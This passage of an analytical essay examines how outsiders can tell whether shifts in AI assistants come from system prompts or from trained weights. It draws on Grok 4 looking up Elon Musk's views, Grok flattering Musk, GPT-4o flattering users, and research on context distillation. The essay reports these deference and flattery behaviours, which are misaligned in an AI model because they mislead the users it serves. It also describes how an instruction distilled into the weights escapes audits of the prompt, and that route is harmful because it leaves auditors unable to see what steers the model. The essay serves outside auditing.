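xAI confirmed the main steps on 15 July. According to the company, the model reasons that as an AI it has no opinion, but knows it is Grok 4 by xAI, so it searches for what xAI or Musk has said "to align itself with the company". This is good evidence, but it was also the least embarrassing explanation available, since it presents the deference as a mistake that the model made on its own.

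*Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, an Associated Press report printed in The Journal, quotes Tim Kellogg, an AI architect at the software company Icertis. He said that Grok's earlier oddities had come from changes to the system prompt, whereas its searches for Musk's views seemed "baked into the core of Grok". He did not know how this had happened. Critics could go further and suspect xAI of secretly training Grok to follow its owner.

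Nobody outside the company can rule this out. xAI had published no system card for Grok 4, and *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists its training methods and data as undisclosed. The article reports that xAI trained Grok 4, unlike Grok 3, to use certain tools. Training that rewarded looking things up before answering could have produced the habit without anybody intending a political effect. xAI could also have deliberately trained Grok to share Musk's opinions, but then it would have had little reason to make Grok look them up. A trained loyalty to Musk would also probably not have disappeared when Willison replaced "you" with "one".

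An auditor could test the two explanations by giving Grok 4 its search tools and removing the system prompt line that names its developer. If the searches for Musk stopped, the inference from identity would be the better explanation. If they continued, the result would be less informative, because the model might know from its training data that xAI made it. No one appears to have published this test.

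Under both explanations, most of the cause is in the weights. Grok 3 could also search X, but the reports began with Grok 4. By 13 July, xAI had added a comment to the prompt saying that relying on its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". Before adding the line about independent analysis, the company promised a fix to the model.

The new line worked, but that does not show the old prompt was at fault, because an instruction can also compensate for a tendency in the weights. OpenAI had also used a system prompt this way when GPT-4o began flattering users, a behaviour it traced to training.

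Grok's partiality to Musk returned in another form in November 2025. Shafaq News' *AI model Grok criticized for exaggerated praise of Elon Musk* reports that Grok ranked him above legendary athletes, and that Musk blamed "adversarial prompting". The Verge found that Grok did not favour him every time. The episode is only weak evidence that the July fix left the underlying tendency in place, because Grok was flattering Musk rather than searching for his views, and xAI had released newer weights by then.

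### Instructions that move into the weights

So far the prompt and the weights have been separate possible causes of a shift. But a company can also remove an instruction from the prompt and train it into the weights, using a technique called context distillation.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced the method as a way to get the effect of a long prompt without sending it every time. The developer trains a model that doesn't see the prompt to give the same answers as a copy that does. If C is the prompt, X the text that follows it, p₀ the original model and p the model in training, the training minimises

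L = D(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X))

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. When L is close to zero, the new model behaves without the prompt as the old one behaved with it.

Context distillation teaches a model to respond as it would after reading the prompt, which is what an operator wants from an instruction such as "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Training a model on the words of the prompt has a different effect. Suppose the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model that reads it will continue with 64, but a model trained on many copies of it will learn to produce lists of numbers and will not start its next answer with 64. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) reports that developers can repeat context distillation with new instructions and overwrite earlier ones, so a company could edit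 the weights repeatedly, much as xAI edited Grok's prompt.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, improved the method and tested it on system prompts. Their student model writes an answer without the prompt. A teacher model that has the prompt then works out how likely it would have been to choose each word, and training pushes the student toward the words the teacher favours. One of their prompts helped models classify text for safety, using collections of hateful and other social media posts. They scored each model on 500 examples:

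| Model | No prompt | With the prompt | After distillation, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 78.1% |

All three models did better after distillation than they had with the prompt in context. Some of that gain probably comes from training on examples of the same task, which the original models had not done. The training took only 50 steps of 128 examples each. The models are small, and Ye and colleagues did not test political instructions, but nothing in the method is specific to safety.

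In the invented scores from earlier, the new prompt moves the old weights from 40 to 52. Suppose the company later distils the new line into the weights and deletes it from the prompt. Users get answers that score 52 before and after the change. The score on a bare call, however, may rise from around 40 to 52, while the public archive shows that the company removed a conservative instruction. An auditor who replays both prompts on the old weights will find a 12-point move to the left that no user experienced.

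Something like this seems to happen in ordinary product development. *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025) describes short instructions in the Claude 3.7 prompt that dealt with known weaknesses, such as miscounting the letters in a word. Anthropic dropped them from the Claude 4 prompt, yet the new model still counted the Rs in "strawberry" correctly. The paper concludes that Anthropic had trained the behaviour into the model, most likely through reinforcement learning. Anthropic has not confirmed this, and a more capable model might count better anyway. The Claude 4 prompt also has a new line telling the model not to open with praise for the user's question. The paper suggests that Anthropic added this line because OpenAI's trouble with flattery came too late to influence Claude 4's training.

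Political instructions could also be moved from the prompt into the weights. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), a paper on making this kind of transfer almost instant, calls persistent safety and alignment prompts "prime candidates for internalization". If such methods become routine, a fast change will be weaker evidence of a prompt edit than it was in July 2025, when Musk promised a different answer by morning. A careful company would still need time to test the new weights, and there is no report that xAI used distillation that week.

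Moving an instruction from the system prompt into the weights has consequences even if every answer the assistant gives stays the same. The instruction then also affects API customers who write their own prompts, and a vendor that has trained a partisan instruction into the model could truthfully show a US agency a system prompt that doesn't contain it.

When a company distils an instruction into a model, responsibility is also clearer than it usually is for a shift that comes from training. Somebody wrote the instruction and chose to train the model on it, just as somebody at xAI wrote the lines of 6 July, although outsiders can no longer read the distilled instruction.

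### From evidence to a verdict

Outsiders rarely get all four scores, so they usually must judge from partial evidence. The table lists the conclusion each pattern supports and what could still overturn it.

| Evidence | Verdict | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The company admits an edit, the wording matches the answers, and the blocked answers return after it removes the text (Grok, February 2025) | Prompt | Something else may have changed the same day |
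| Old and new prompts give different answers on one dated model, and no new weights arrived in between | Prompt | The published text may be incomplete |
| Two versions of a model give different answers under the same prompt, or with none (DeepSeek's V3 and R1) | Weights | The provider may add hidden text |
| The prompt and the bare answers stay the same, but the new version follows the prompt more strongly | Weights | Only a test of the same prompt on both versions can show this |
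| A behaviour arrives with a new model, no published line asks for it, and an added line curbs it (Grok 4's searches for Musk's views) | Weights, probably | An unpublished instruction may have asked for it |
| A line disappears from the prompt, and the bare model now does what the line required | Weights, which may now contain the old instruction | The new model may have learned the behaviour in some other way |
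| The app deletes a reply that it has already begun to show (DeepSeek's app) | Another part of the product: a filter | The weights may censor the subject as well |
| The live assistant's answers move, but the API's answers under the published prompt do not | Undetermined: an unpublished prompt edit, app-only weights or another part of the product | Any of these could produce the same gap |
| A new prompt and new weights arrive together, and the old weights are no longer available (Grok, July 2025) | Undetermined | A replay on the new weights shows the prompt's effect there, but not the interaction |
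| A few users post surprising replies | Undetermined | The replies may differ by chance |
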